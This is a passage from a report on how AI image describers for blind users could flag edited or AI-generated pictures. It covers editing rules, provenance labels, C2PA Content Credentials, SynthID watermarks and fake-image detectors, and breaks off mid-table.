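Most of these checks test whether the description matches the picture, but someone worried about the flood post needs to know whether the picture matches the event. The table separates those two uses. Its last column is an inference, because these studies did not test the checks on fake photographs.

| Check | Could it reveal a wrong description? | Could it reveal that the flood picture is misleading? |
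|---|---|---|
| Ask a second describer what is in the picture | Often | Only if the second describer adds an authenticity flag |
| Send the picture again or repeat the question | Sometimes | Only if the new answer includes a flag |
| Touch or shake the object | Yes, if it is within reach | No |
| Ask a sighted person | Usually | Sometimes for versions A and B, rarely for version C |
| Compare it with existing knowledge | Sometimes | Yes, if the scene conflicts with something the person knows |
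| Look for other reports of the event | Rarely | Sometimes, by showing that the flood did not happen |

Suppose Be My AI and ChatGPT both describe brown water reaching two hospital beds. Their agreement gives the listener better reason to believe that the picture shows this, but no more reason to believe that the hospital flooded. It could be harmful if it feels like hearing from two witnesses, because both descriptions come from the same file. The models may also make the same mistakes, such as counting five fingers on a hand that has six.

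Blind people can retake a blurred photo of a label at home, but they don't have the object shown in a posted picture to photograph again. Sending the same file to the describer a second time can correct a random error in the description, but if the image is fake, the new description is still based on the fake.

A sighted friend can help more, especially if the blind person asks whether the picture looks fake as well as what it shows. The friend may still miss a convincing fake, though someone who knows the named hospital might notice that the corridor is wrong.

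A listener could similarly ask the describer what in the picture identifies the hospital or the date. If the answer is that nothing does, the listener learns that this detail comes only from the post. This would not prove that the picture was misleading, but the listener would know which part of the claim still needed checking.

Listeners can sometimes spot an implausible scene from what they already know, for example that the hospital stands on a hill. Smaller oddities are harder to interpret. Alharbi and colleagues' participants were so used to text-recognition errors that they corrected them automatically, understanding "dot corn" as "dot com" and "Heetos" as "Cheetos". This habit is sensible with a food packet, but with a synthetic image it could lead someone to dismiss gibberish on a hospital sign as another misreading by the app.

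Blind users may also blame themselves for strange answers. Participants in Adnin and Das's study tended to suspect their own prompts or uploads. One said, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." When Be My AI confused a man's left and right hands, another participant thought the image had not uploaded correctly. If a describer reported a sixth finger on the nurse's hand, a listener would have to decide whether the upload, the model or the picture was at fault.

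The most useful way to check the flood post is probably to consult a source other than the picture. The teacher who had asked about the vending machine also used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone. To test the answer, the teacher dialled the number, reached the school counsellor and learned that the description was wrong without anyone looking at the phone. Someone checking the flood post could similarly call the hospital or read the local news, which could reveal that the flood was invented. If the hospital really had flooded, though, these checks would confirm the flood but not whether the picture showed it.

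Blind users make these checks only some of the time. Some of Adnin and Das's participants said they trusted generative AI "99%" or "99.999%" of the time, partly because its answers were detailed and because it made them less dependent on sighted people. They checked an answer only when it concerned money, health or work, or seemed "fishy". A request for donations might prompt a check, but a plausible picture in a post with no such request probably would not.

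## Which edits a describer should mention

A describer that flagged every edited picture would flag almost every phone photo. Many phones take several frames in quick succession and merge them to keep detail in both the bright and dark parts of a scene, a process called high dynamic range (HDR). Most phone owners never notice it. A useful rule has to separate that kind of processing from edits that change what the picture shows, such as painting water into a hospital corridor.

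The edits below run roughly from the lightest processing to pictures that no camera took.

1. Exposure and noise reduction: a phone brightens a dim kitchen and smooths away the grain.
2. Cropping: a campaign cuts the empty half of a hall out of a photo of its rally.
3. Beauty filter: an app smooths a man's skin and narrows his jaw.
4. Background blur: a phone's portrait mode blurs the street behind a child.
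5. Removing a bystander: a tourist erases a stranger from a photo of a fountain, and software fills the gap with paving.
6. Generative fill: someone selects the floor of a corridor and an AI tool paints floodwater over it, as in version B of the hospital picture.
7. Face swap: someone puts a mayor's face on a man in handcuffs.
8. Full generation: an image generator produces the whole scene, as in version A.

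Edits further down the list aren't always more likely to mislead someone. The cropped hall could mislead a voter, while a face swap between two friends at a birthday party probably fools nobody.

### Rules for news photographs

Photojournalism has some of the oldest and strictest rules on editing. World Press Photo, which runs an international contest for news and documentary photographs, wants entries to give "an accurate and fair representation of the scene the photographer witnessed" (*Why manipulation matters*). Its 2026 rules forbid "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects" within the frame (*What counts as manipulation*). Erasing a shadow or a mark on someone's skin is enough to exclude a photograph. Photographers may crop out extraneous details and remove sensor dust. They may also adjust colour, unless the result differs greatly from the original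 colours or the change hides something.

The contest applies the same reasoning to AI. It allows some AI noise reduction and automatic contrast adjustment, but it bans generative fill and AI enlarging tools because they add information that the camera did not capture.

The contest's rule on phone pictures is too strict for a describer to follow. The photographer Glyn Dewis points out in *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* that phone pictures qualify only if they were taken in standard mode, so HDR and portrait mode both disqualify an entry. A describer that applied this rule would flag a large share of ordinary family photos. The contest also requires photographers who reach the later rounds to hand over their original camera files, evidence that a describer does not have.

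### The EU's definition of a deep fake

The European Union's AI Act, whose transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, defines a deep fake partly by its effect on people. A deep fake is content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret this definition broadly. "Existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so an invented hospital corridor qualifies but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, but it does depend on what the likely audience expects, so the Commission excludes ordinary special effects in films. A fake made by hand and a genuine photograph presented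 as showing a different flood are also excluded, because neither involves AI.

The Act separately requires AI tools to mark their output in machine-readable form, except for "standard editing" and changes that do not substantially alter the original. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include noise reduction, minor cropping, red-eye removal, blurring faces and deleting backgrounds. Its examples of edits that need a mark include replacing faces, changing someone's body shape or skin colour, and removing or inserting people or objects in a way that "changes meaning and substance of the content".

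The Commission lets AI tools turn a black-and-white photograph into a colour one without marking the result. A describer might then tell a blind person researching a great-grandmother's wedding that the bride wore a pale green dress, when software had guessed the colour.

These rules treat the removal of a passer-by from a photograph very differently. The Commission says such an edit may be too minor to create a deep fake, but warns that substantial changes to the background of a journalistic image may mislead. World Press Photo would exclude the photograph in either case.

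### Categories for sources and edits

Software that records an image's history needs a fixed list of categories. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news organisations, maintains one with short definitions (IPTC, 2024). HDR on a phone counts as "computational capture" and is still considered a sample of real life. Sharpening and noise reduction count as "algorithmically-altered media" if they do not change the main content. "Edited using Generative AI" covers any "augmentation, correction or enhancement" with a generative model, and "Created using Generative AI" covers images generated entirely by AI. Content Credentials, the signed records that some cameras and editing tools attach to files, use these categories in their lists of edits.

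These categories mostly record the kind of tool used and give little information about how much a picture changed. "Edited using Generative AI" applies whether the AI sharpened a blurred road sign or added floodwater to a picture of a hospital. An earlier definition, in IPTC's *NewsCodes Concept* (2023), was narrower and concerned combining AI-generated material with other media. IPTC has also retired its category for photographs with minor human edits, and "Human-edited media" now covers both a slight colour correction and a tear painted onto someone's cheek.

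The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, leaves a similar gap. Its first draft asked publishers to sort their material into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the final version dropped that requirement but offers separate icons for generated and modified content. The second icon is for human-made content altered with AI, whether the alteration is large or small (PPC Land, 2026).

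### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta drew public criticism for a label that could depend on which editing tool was used, however small the edit. In May 2024 it began marking posts on its platforms "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that other companies' software had written into the files. Several Photoshop tools left such a signal after small edits. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) complained that the label could appear on a picture that was "99% or more untouched by AI".

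Photographers objected to a Meta label that suggested they had not taken their own pictures. In July 2024 Meta renamed it "AI info", meant to cover content made or edited with AI, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new name was less insulting to photographers, but people could no longer tell from it whether AI had been used to make an image or to edit one.

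Meta later put the label on the post if an image had a signal that AI had created it. If AI had only modified the image, the information was in a menu, according to Meta's help page earlier in 2026. The page's example of a modification was using an AI tool to change an image's size or colour. But using an AI tool to add a weapon to someone's hand is also a modification, so a serious change could be disclosed in the same menu as a trivial one.

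The problem returned in 2026, when gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* reported that users were finding Instagram's AI label on photos after removing the background in Canva, a design tool. Some wholly generated images had no label. The Commission lists background removal among its exempt edits, so Instagram was labelling an edit that EU law does not require an AI tool to mark.

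Meta announced its current rule on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that anyone who posts a realistic AI-generated image on Instagram or Facebook must now label it. Meta will show unlabelled images to fewer people and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule. Creators can ask for a review if they think Meta has made a mistake. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, the rule applies to AI-made images that someone could reasonably mistake for real photos.

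Instagram's disclosure requirement exempts obviously unreal pictures and minimally edited photographs. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) gives cropping and brightness adjustments as examples of minor edits. Both are slight changes, and it is harder to predict how Meta will treat a photograph in which a bystander has been erased or a jaw narrowed.

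### Three tests for an edit

These rules combine three tests, and a describer's developer would have to decide which one matters most. The technique test is whether someone used AI. The depiction test is whether the picture now shows something the camera did not record. The conclusion test is whether the edit would change what a viewer believes about the matter at hand.

| Edit | Technique: was AI involved? | Depiction: does the picture show something different? | Conclusion: would a viewer be misled? |
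|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and noise reduction | Often | No | Rarely |
| Cropping | Usually not | No, what remains is unchanged | Sometimes |
| Beauty filter | Often | Yes, if it reshapes the face | If the person's looks matter |
| Background blur | Often | Slightly, by hiding detail | Rarely |
| Removing a bystander | Depends on the tool | Yes | If it matters who was there |
| Generative fill | Yes | Usually | Depends on what it adds |
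| Face swap | Usually | Yes | Usually, unless the joke is clear |
| Full generation | Yes | Yes, all of it | If people take it for a photograph |

The technique test is the easiest to state, but it is the worst guide to what a listener needs to know. It would flag the brightened kitchen photo if the phone had used an AI noise filter, but not a photo that a skilled retoucher had falsified by hand. It also becomes less useful as phones and editing programs build AI into ordinary functions.

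The depiction test handles both cases correctly. It is close to World Press Photo's rule, and it requires no judgement about anyone's motives. But it does not cover the campaign's cropped photo. Every person left in the frame was really there, yet the voter still believes that the hall was full. World Press Photo permits a crop only if it removes "extraneous details", and the empty part of the hall is relevant to a story about turnout.

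Of the three tests, only the conclusion test catches either that crop or version C of the flood picture, which nobody edited.

Satire, by contrast, can fail the technique and depiction tests without misleading people. A generated picture of a finance minister sawing through the branch she is sitting on fails both, but hardly anyone would conclude that she had climbed a tree. A blind listener would get the joke from an ordinary description. A realistic picture of the same minister asleep in parliament is harder to judge, because people who know the account is satirical will laugh, but others may believe it. The Commission still expects disclosure for satirical deep fakes. Only where the satire is evident does it allow a lighter form that does not spoil the work.

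A newspaper might print a generated picture of a flooded ward above an article on hospital planning, with a caption explaining that AI made it. Sighted readers who see the caption should draw no false conclusion, so the image passes the conclusion test for them. It fails for a blind reader who shares only the picture with a describer, because that reader doesn't get the caption.

Whether an edit matters can depend on who is asking. Suppose a man uses a filter to narrow his jaw in a photo. If he sends it to his sister, the edit may not matter, because she knows what he looks like. But if he puts it on his dating profile, a blind woman deciding whether to meet him may want to know about the edit, because it changes the answer she gets when she asks the describer what he looks like.

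The same product photo can pass one test and fail another. In the Commission's example, an advertisement showing a real car against an AI-generated background is not a deep fake as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. An AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is does count as one. Meta's rule for advertisements is closer to the technique test, because Meta labels images that its own generative tools have "created or materially edited" and gives background generation as an example. The Commission's approach would serve someone buying a used car better, and a rule that also covered a scratch edited out by hand would be better still.

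### Tears added to an arrest photograph

Changing one detail in a photograph can matter a great deal. In January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked calmly ahead. The White House then posted an altered version in which she was crying.

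Nekima Levy Armstrong's lawyer described her as "calm and composed", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she released her own video of the arrest the next day. According to Latin Times (2026), the White House acknowledged the alteration and presented it as part of its messaging. The tears may not have been the only change, since a columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that her face also appeared darker.

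The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermark check initially flagged the picture, which is relevant to the technique test. But tears painted by hand would have misled people just as well. Under the depiction test, the edit clearly should be mentioned, because the camera recorded a woman who was not crying. The same is true under the conclusion test, because the edit made her appear to have broken down.

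A White House spokesperson responded to the criticism with "The memes will continue." This amounts to calling the picture a joke, but the image was realistic and its caption announced a real arrest. Under the Commission's guidelines, used here only for comparison, that defense would carry little weight. They require satire to be evident to the people who see it, and content that both informs and entertains counts as informative.

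A describer might have summed up the original as "A woman looks calmly ahead as an officer leads her away" and the altered version as "A woman sobs as an officer leads her away." Even a one-sentence description of the altered version would almost certainly mention the tears, so the edit that most needed a flag was also the one an accurate description was most likely to repeat.

### What a describer would need to know

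A describer that receives only the image cannot apply any of the three tests reliably, though it comes closest with the technique test. An invisible watermark or a signed record may show that AI made or edited the picture, if either has survived and the app checks for it. Otherwise, the describer has to guess from flaws in the pixels.

A describer needs to know what the picture looked like before it was edited to apply the depiction test. Newspapers could check this in Levy Armstrong's case because Noem had already posted the original. A detailed edit record could sometimes provide the same information. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that verification sites show where an image was edited and, when possible, small copies of the pictures that went into it. A describer with that information could tell a listener that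 someone had added the tears, which is far more useful than saying only that the image was edited. The report also cautions that a valid record does not prove that the content is true.

To apply the conclusion test, a describer also needs the post containing the image and the user's purpose. A screenshot can supply the post, and the user's question often reveals the purpose. For example, someone who asks "Is this what he really looks like?" wants to know about a beauty filter.

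The depiction test is probably the best default, and the user's question should decide what else to mention. If a describer has good evidence that someone added, removed or altered a person, an object, an event or readable text, it should mention the change when it affects something in the description. It can leave out noise reduction, background blur and small colour corrections unless the user asks about them. A one-sentence description of the tourist's fountain photo wouldn't need to mention the erased stranger, because it would have left the stranger out even if the photo were unedited. If the user asks whether anyone else was there, the describer should say that a stranger was erased.

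One objection is that this default lets a developer decide which changes a blind person hears about, while a sighted person with the same file could inspect the whole edit history. The describer can mostly answer this objection by giving the full history to anyone who asks. A harder problem is that the default still misses the cropped rally photograph and the old flood photograph, because everything in both is real.

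## Reading an image's origin from signed metadata and watermarks

A describer can only mention an edit that it has evidence of. Some of the best evidence comes from the image generator, camera or editing program that made or edited the picture, which can attach a signed record to the file or hide a watermark in the pixels. Both are provenance signals, which carry information about an image's origin and edits. They are usually better evidence than a guess based on how the picture looks, but most pictures don't have one, and a signal may be lost before the picture reaches a blind person's describer.

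### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Someone could make version A of the flood picture, the fully synthetic one, with a generator that supports the standard.

1. Assertions: the generator writes a list of statements about the picture. Guidance from C2PA requires at least one, on whether the file is new or an existing file that someone opened for editing. A newly generated picture also needs a source type, which here would be IPTC's "Created using Generative AI".
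2. Hash: the generator puts the image data through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing a single pixel would produce a completely different code.
3. Signature: the company behind the generator signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. Certificate: an outside organisation issues a certificate that links the public key to the company.
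5. Validation: later, a checking program called a validator confirms that the file has a signed record and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

The check can end in three ways, and each is easy to misread.

| Result | What it means | What a listener might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A trusted signer made these statements, and the protected data has not changed since | The scene is real |
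| Broken | Something changed after signing, or the validator cannot trust the signature | Someone faked the picture |
| Absent | The file has no record | The picture is genuine |

A broken record can have an innocent cause. If a program shrinks a photograph but keeps the old record, the hashes no longer match.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a valid record can establish a picture's chain of custody without showing that the event in it happened. A camera signs a photograph of a staged scene the same way it signs one of a real flood. The old photograph in version C could have a flawless record and still mislead readers of the post.

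How far to trust the statements also depends on where the file was signed. Young and colleagues consider a well-run data centre the safest place, because the person making the picture has no control over the signing software. On a personal computer, the owner can alter almost any program, so the statements may have been false from the start, even if a valid record shows that nobody has changed the file since signing. Phones are easier to secure than computers. Version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, lets a certificate reflect how secure the signing device was, although a validator still has to convey that to the user.

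### How an invisible watermark works

A screenshot loses the signed record because it doesn't keep the original file's metadata. An invisible watermark can survive because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one of the best-documented invisible watermarks, Google's SynthID.

SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After a generator has finished a picture, the encoder changes its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The decoder later checks a picture for those changes. Google trains the networks to avoid missing the mark in a marked picture or finding one in an unmarked picture. It also applies everyday edits, such as cropping and compression, to the training pictures so that the decoder learns to find the mark afterwards. A stronger mark would be easier to detect but also easier to see, and the main constraint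 is that the marked picture has to look the same as the original.

The decoder produces a score, and Google has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues do this by comparing the new picture's score with those of pictures known to be unmarked. If *k* of *n* unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, they calculate (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1). With 9,999 unmarked pictures, of which nine score at least as high, the result is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%. If the system reports a watermark only when this figure is 0.1% or lower, it should wrongly flag no more than about one unmarked picture in a thousand.

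A similar comparison with marked pictures shows whether the score would be unusually low for a marked picture. When a score is plausible for both marked and unmarked pictures, perhaps because heavy editing has damaged the mark, the system can decline to answer.

The most quoted accuracy figure for SynthID, which the paper confirms, is a detection rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google DeepMind ran the test itself on SynthID-O, a version it offers to partner companies. The researchers watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 types of everyday edit at their most severe settings. The 99.72% is the average across those edits, and the next best watermark scored 83.37%. SynthID-O did worst on combinations of several edits, where it still detected 98.06% of the watermarks.

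These are strong results for accidental damage, but they don't show how well the watermark resists deliberate removal. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to defeat every current method. The results also don't directly measure the tool the public uses. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no published accuracy rate for it.

A detected watermark shows that AI was involved but not how much it changed. Some companies watermark real photographs that someone has edited with AI, so Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, goes too far in writing that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. A watermark is enough for the previous section's technique test but not for its depiction test. If someone used a tool that adds watermarks for both pictures, a detector would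 give the same result for the invented corridor in version A and the real corridor with added water in version B.

### Which pictures have a signal in late 2026

Google puts its SynthID watermark on all images its own AI tools generate. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo. OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao also use SynthID. Apple joined them this autumn with iOS 27.2, which marks pictures from Apple's Image Playground generator and some AI-edited photos, according to Chawake's *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* (2026). The update was out by November, according to Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026).

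Cameras more often use signed records, which can help show that a photograph is genuine. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and several Canon, Leica and Nikon cameras among recent devices with Content Credentials.

Apple has built a separate system for the iPhone 18 Pro. In a special camera mode, the sensor signs its data at the moment of capture (Apple, 2026). The phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which develop it into a reference image that nobody can alter, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026). The feature is opt-in, so most iPhone photos won't have a reference image.

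In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has worked on trustworthy cameras for more than a decade, welcomed the feature but noted unanswered questions. Developers were more sceptical, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that some asked what the signature would prove if the camera had been pointed at a screen. Reference images have Apple's own signature, so a describer that reads only Content Credentials may not be able to check them.

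The tools for reading these signals are also divided between companies:

| Tool | What it reads | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google's public SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple promised "soon" in October | The user must sign in and upload the file |
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks | Misses other companies' marks |
| OpenAI's verification site | OpenAI's SynthID marks | Misses other companies' marks |
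| Google Messages on Android | Content Credentials | Works only if the file still has its record |

The public detector is the newest of these. Google announced it on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). Until then, only selected journalists, researchers and other testers could use it.

Around the start of September, Google Messages added a feature that can report whether a picture came from a camera and whether someone edited it with AI (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). If the record includes an edit but not the tool used, the app reports that AI "may" have been involved.

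According to Young and colleagues' comparison, watermarks resist removal by social media platforms, but signed metadata on its own does not. From January 2027, California law is due to require large platforms to check for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and let users inspect it easily.

### Why a missing signal proves nothing

For a still image, Google's detector returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". It has no result for uncertain cases, so a damaged mark presumably comes back as "not detected". According to Rijo's summary of Google's FAQ, a "not detected" result does not rule out AI.

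A checker may find no mark in a synthetic picture for several reasons. The generator may not have added one, as with many models that people download and run themselves. The picture may have been made before the generator's developer adopted watermarks. Heavy compression may have damaged the mark, or the user may have chosen a checker that doesn't read that developer's marks. A picture that someone falsified by hand may also have no AI mark.

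Jia and colleagues suggest measuring a signal's durability, the chance that a checker can still read it after the changes a picture undergoes on its usual route. Durability depends on the route as well as the technology. For example, a signed record might nearly always survive being sent as an email attachment but never survive a screenshot.

If Google's detector finds no watermark, the picture is slightly less likely to have come straight from one of the four companies' current tools. But someone faking a flood to collect donations can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so the result is least informative for images made by people determined to deceive. The detector also finds no watermark in most genuine photographs.

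The opposite mistake is to distrust any photograph that lacks a record. Young and colleagues expect this to become more common as people get used to seeing signed pictures. This distrust would hurt people who document a disaster or a human rights abuse on a phone that doesn't support signing.

### Microsoft's case for combining signals

A signed record contains much more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. Young and colleagues' report for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, recommends linking the two. The watermark would contain a reference number that a validator could use to retrieve a stored copy of the signed record if the original were missing.

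The team considered pictures that an AI service had generated and signed in a secure data centre. They worked out 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from the signed record, the watermark and a fingerprint (a code used to find similar pictures in a database). Twenty combinations gave high confidence, either because the record in the file was valid or because the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file.

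Both routes require the picture to match the hash exactly. Many describers convert or shrink the picture before sending it to a model, and the new copy no longer matches. The watermark may still be readable, but Young and colleagues would treat it as low-confidence evidence. A describer would therefore need to check the original before converting or shrinking it.

The report advises companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Any weaker result they do show should look clearly different, and forensic investigators should be able to see signals unsuitable for the public. One reason is what the report calls reversal attacks, which make a genuine picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look genuine.

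Suppose the hospital in the named town really did flood, and someone who wants to deny it uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. They then circulate the marked copy as proof that the flood was fake. The mark is correct, because the tool did edit the picture, but a checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" would help the deception.

Young and colleagues' defence is the edit display mentioned in the previous section, which would let people see how little changed. A blind user would need a describer to put that display into words, for example by reporting that only a small patch of wall changed. A describer with only a watermark result could say that AI edited or generated at least part of the picture, but it should not say that the flood is fake.

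A synthetic picture can also look genuine if its signed metadata falsely describes it as a camera photograph. Protecting against this depends on secure signing devices and on validators that stop trusting a signer after a security failure.

Ordinary metadata needs even more caution. The usual date and camera fields in a photo file are unsigned, and people can change them without leaving a trace. An app that reads those fields aloud should not present them as verified.

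Microsoft's advice makes sense for a small icon that people will read as a verdict, but it may be too strict for a describer, which can explain what a watermark does and doesn't prove. If the describer withheld a clear watermark result, a blind listener would have less information than a sighted person could get from Google's public detector.

### Security flaws in Content Credentials

Microsoft's high-confidence routes depend on validators working properly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that validators often don't. The team included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one from the US National Security Agency. They studied the specifications and tested C2PA-certified products.

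Their most serious complaint is that C2PA does not require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. An issuer can revoke a certificate if its signing key is no longer safe. Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025, after someone showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI image. Months later, one validator still reported the signature on such an image as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Neither told the user about the revocation.

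The researchers also found that they could change the displayed signing date of some files without validators detecting the change. They changed the location on a Pixel 10 Pro photo, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. Google had left the location outside the protected part of the file so that people could remove it for privacy. Some records expire. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

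Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. According to the researchers, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

Microsoft and its critics partly agree, despite their different conclusions. Young and colleagues also warn about insecure signing devices and outdated lists of trusted signers. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the underlying cryptography sound but object to how C2PA uses it.

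For a describer, these flaws matter most when an image carries a record of camera capture. Someone spreading a fake has a motive to make it look as though a camera took it, and a false date or location could support a false caption. Few people would want to label their own fake as AI-generated. A describer can therefore give more weight to a valid record of AI generation than to one of camera capture, provided it allows for reversal attacks.

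### Whether the signal reaches a blind user

For a blind person to learn an image's origin from signed metadata or a watermark, the describer has to receive a copy of the image that still has that signal, something has to check the signal, and the result has to reach the person as speech or braille.

The first stage depends largely on how the user shares the picture. The table is an inference from how the two technologies work, because these sources did not test them with describers.

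| What the user gives the app | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Present, if the app reads it before making a copy | Probably readable |
| A picture saved from a social network | Often gone | Probably readable, unless heavily compressed |
| A screenshot | Gone | Probably readable |
| A view of a screen through a phone or camera glasses | Gone | Uncertain |

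Models that don't receive metadata, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, can't use a signed record unless the app reads it first. A watermark arrives with the pixels, but it is meant to be imperceptible, and only a matching decoder can detect it reliably. An ordinary vision-language model would therefore describe the marked corridor exactly as it would an unmarked one.

The second stage is easier for signed records because C2PA is an open standard. An app's developer can add a validator without asking a watermark company for access.

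Reading a SynthID watermark requires Google's decoder. The public detector is unsuitable for an app that checks every picture, because Google sets daily limits and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. The restrictions are there for security, because unlimited access would help attackers study the decoder. A describer's developer would need a separate arrangement for access, but not new technology. Gowal and colleagues describe an arrangement in which other companies use the encoder and decoder as a service and can offer detection to their own users.

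Google has built SynthID checking into the Gemini app, so someone who uses Gemini as a describer can check for a watermark in the same app. But if Simons is right that it recognises only Google's watermarks, it would not detect one on a picture from ChatGPT.

If the describer doesn't check an image's origin, blind users have to check it themselves. To use Google's detector, they must save the picture, open a website, sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and upload the file. In Google Messages, they press and hold the message, choose Info and scroll down to "How this was made". Both results include text, which a screen reader should be able to read aloud if Google has coded the page properly. But users are unlikely to take these steps unless they already suspect the picture.

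Google receives about a million verification requests a day, according to Rijo, a small number compared with the more than 100 billion items it had marked by May.

A platform could instead show the result beside the picture. An icon would need a text label for a screen reader to read aloud, and few of the blind participants in Ide and colleagues' study found platform labels even when they were text. Putting the result in the image description avoids this problem, because the user is already listening to the description.

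### Version A with and without a surviving mark

Suppose the person behind the flood post made version A with one of Google's generators, and the file originally had both a signed record and a SynthID watermark. The social network shrank the picture and discarded the record. A blind user then took a screenshot of the post and shared it with a describer. The watermark has probably survived both the resizing and the screenshot.

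If the describer can use Google's decoder, the user might hear:

> Brown water floods a hospital corridor and reaches the mattresses of two empty beds. The image has a hidden watermark showing that AI made or edited at least part of it.

The listener now has good reason not to treat the picture as evidence of a flood. The watermark can't show whether AI invented the whole corridor or only added the water. The lost record could have shown which, and the describer could have read it if the user had received the original file.

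If the describer has no access to the decoder, the user hears only the first sentence. The watermark is still in the picture, and anyone who uploaded the screenshot to Google's detector would probably find it. This kind of missed fake is the easiest to prevent, because the describer only needs access to the decoder.

If the person used a generator that adds no mark, Google's decoder finds nothing, just as it would in an ordinary photograph of a real flood. The describer then has no provenance signal to report and should not tell the listener that the picture passed a check. Any warning would have to be based on the picture itself or on other information about the flood.

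## Judging from the picture alone whether it is fake

Without a readable watermark or signed record, a describer has to judge a picture from its pixels and any text visible in it. It can pass the picture to a specialised detector, which looks for statistical traces that people usually can't see, or ask a vision-language model whether anything looks wrong. Both kinds of tool do well on some collections of fakes but miss many fakes that circulate online and most small edits.

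### From pixels to a verdict

Developers train a specialised detector on large collections of pictures labelled real or fake, until it gives fakes high scores and real photographs low ones. The detector learns to recognise traces of how the fakes were made. For example, many generators enlarge a small internal version of the picture, which can leave faint, regular patterns.

A detector learns which features to use from its training data, and those features may mean nothing to a person. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had people mark the visible flaws in generated images and then tested seven detectors. The detectors were not consistently more accurate on images with visible flaws than on images without them, and one concentrated on smooth areas of background.

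A detector gives each picture a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags the picture as fake if the score passes a threshold. Many developers use 0.5. *Déjà VAE* (2026) instead sets the threshold using genuine photographs, much as Gowal and colleagues did for SynthID using pictures without the watermark. If the target for false alarms is 5%, the detector should wrongly flag about one in 20 similar photographs, though the rate may differ for blurred or heavily compressed ones.

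A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on its threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) recalibrated one detector and raised its average accuracy across eight generators from 91.4% to 96.6%.

A vision-language model needs no special training for this task. It receives the picture with a question such as "Is this a real photograph?" and answers in words. The answer can draw on general knowledge as well as flaws a person might notice in the picture. For a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3's answer mentioned irregular letters and flames, and also that the sign had survived the wildfire.

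### Fakes caught and photographs wrongly marked

That example comes from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, who tested 24 models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall, with these results:

| | Marked fake | Marked real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
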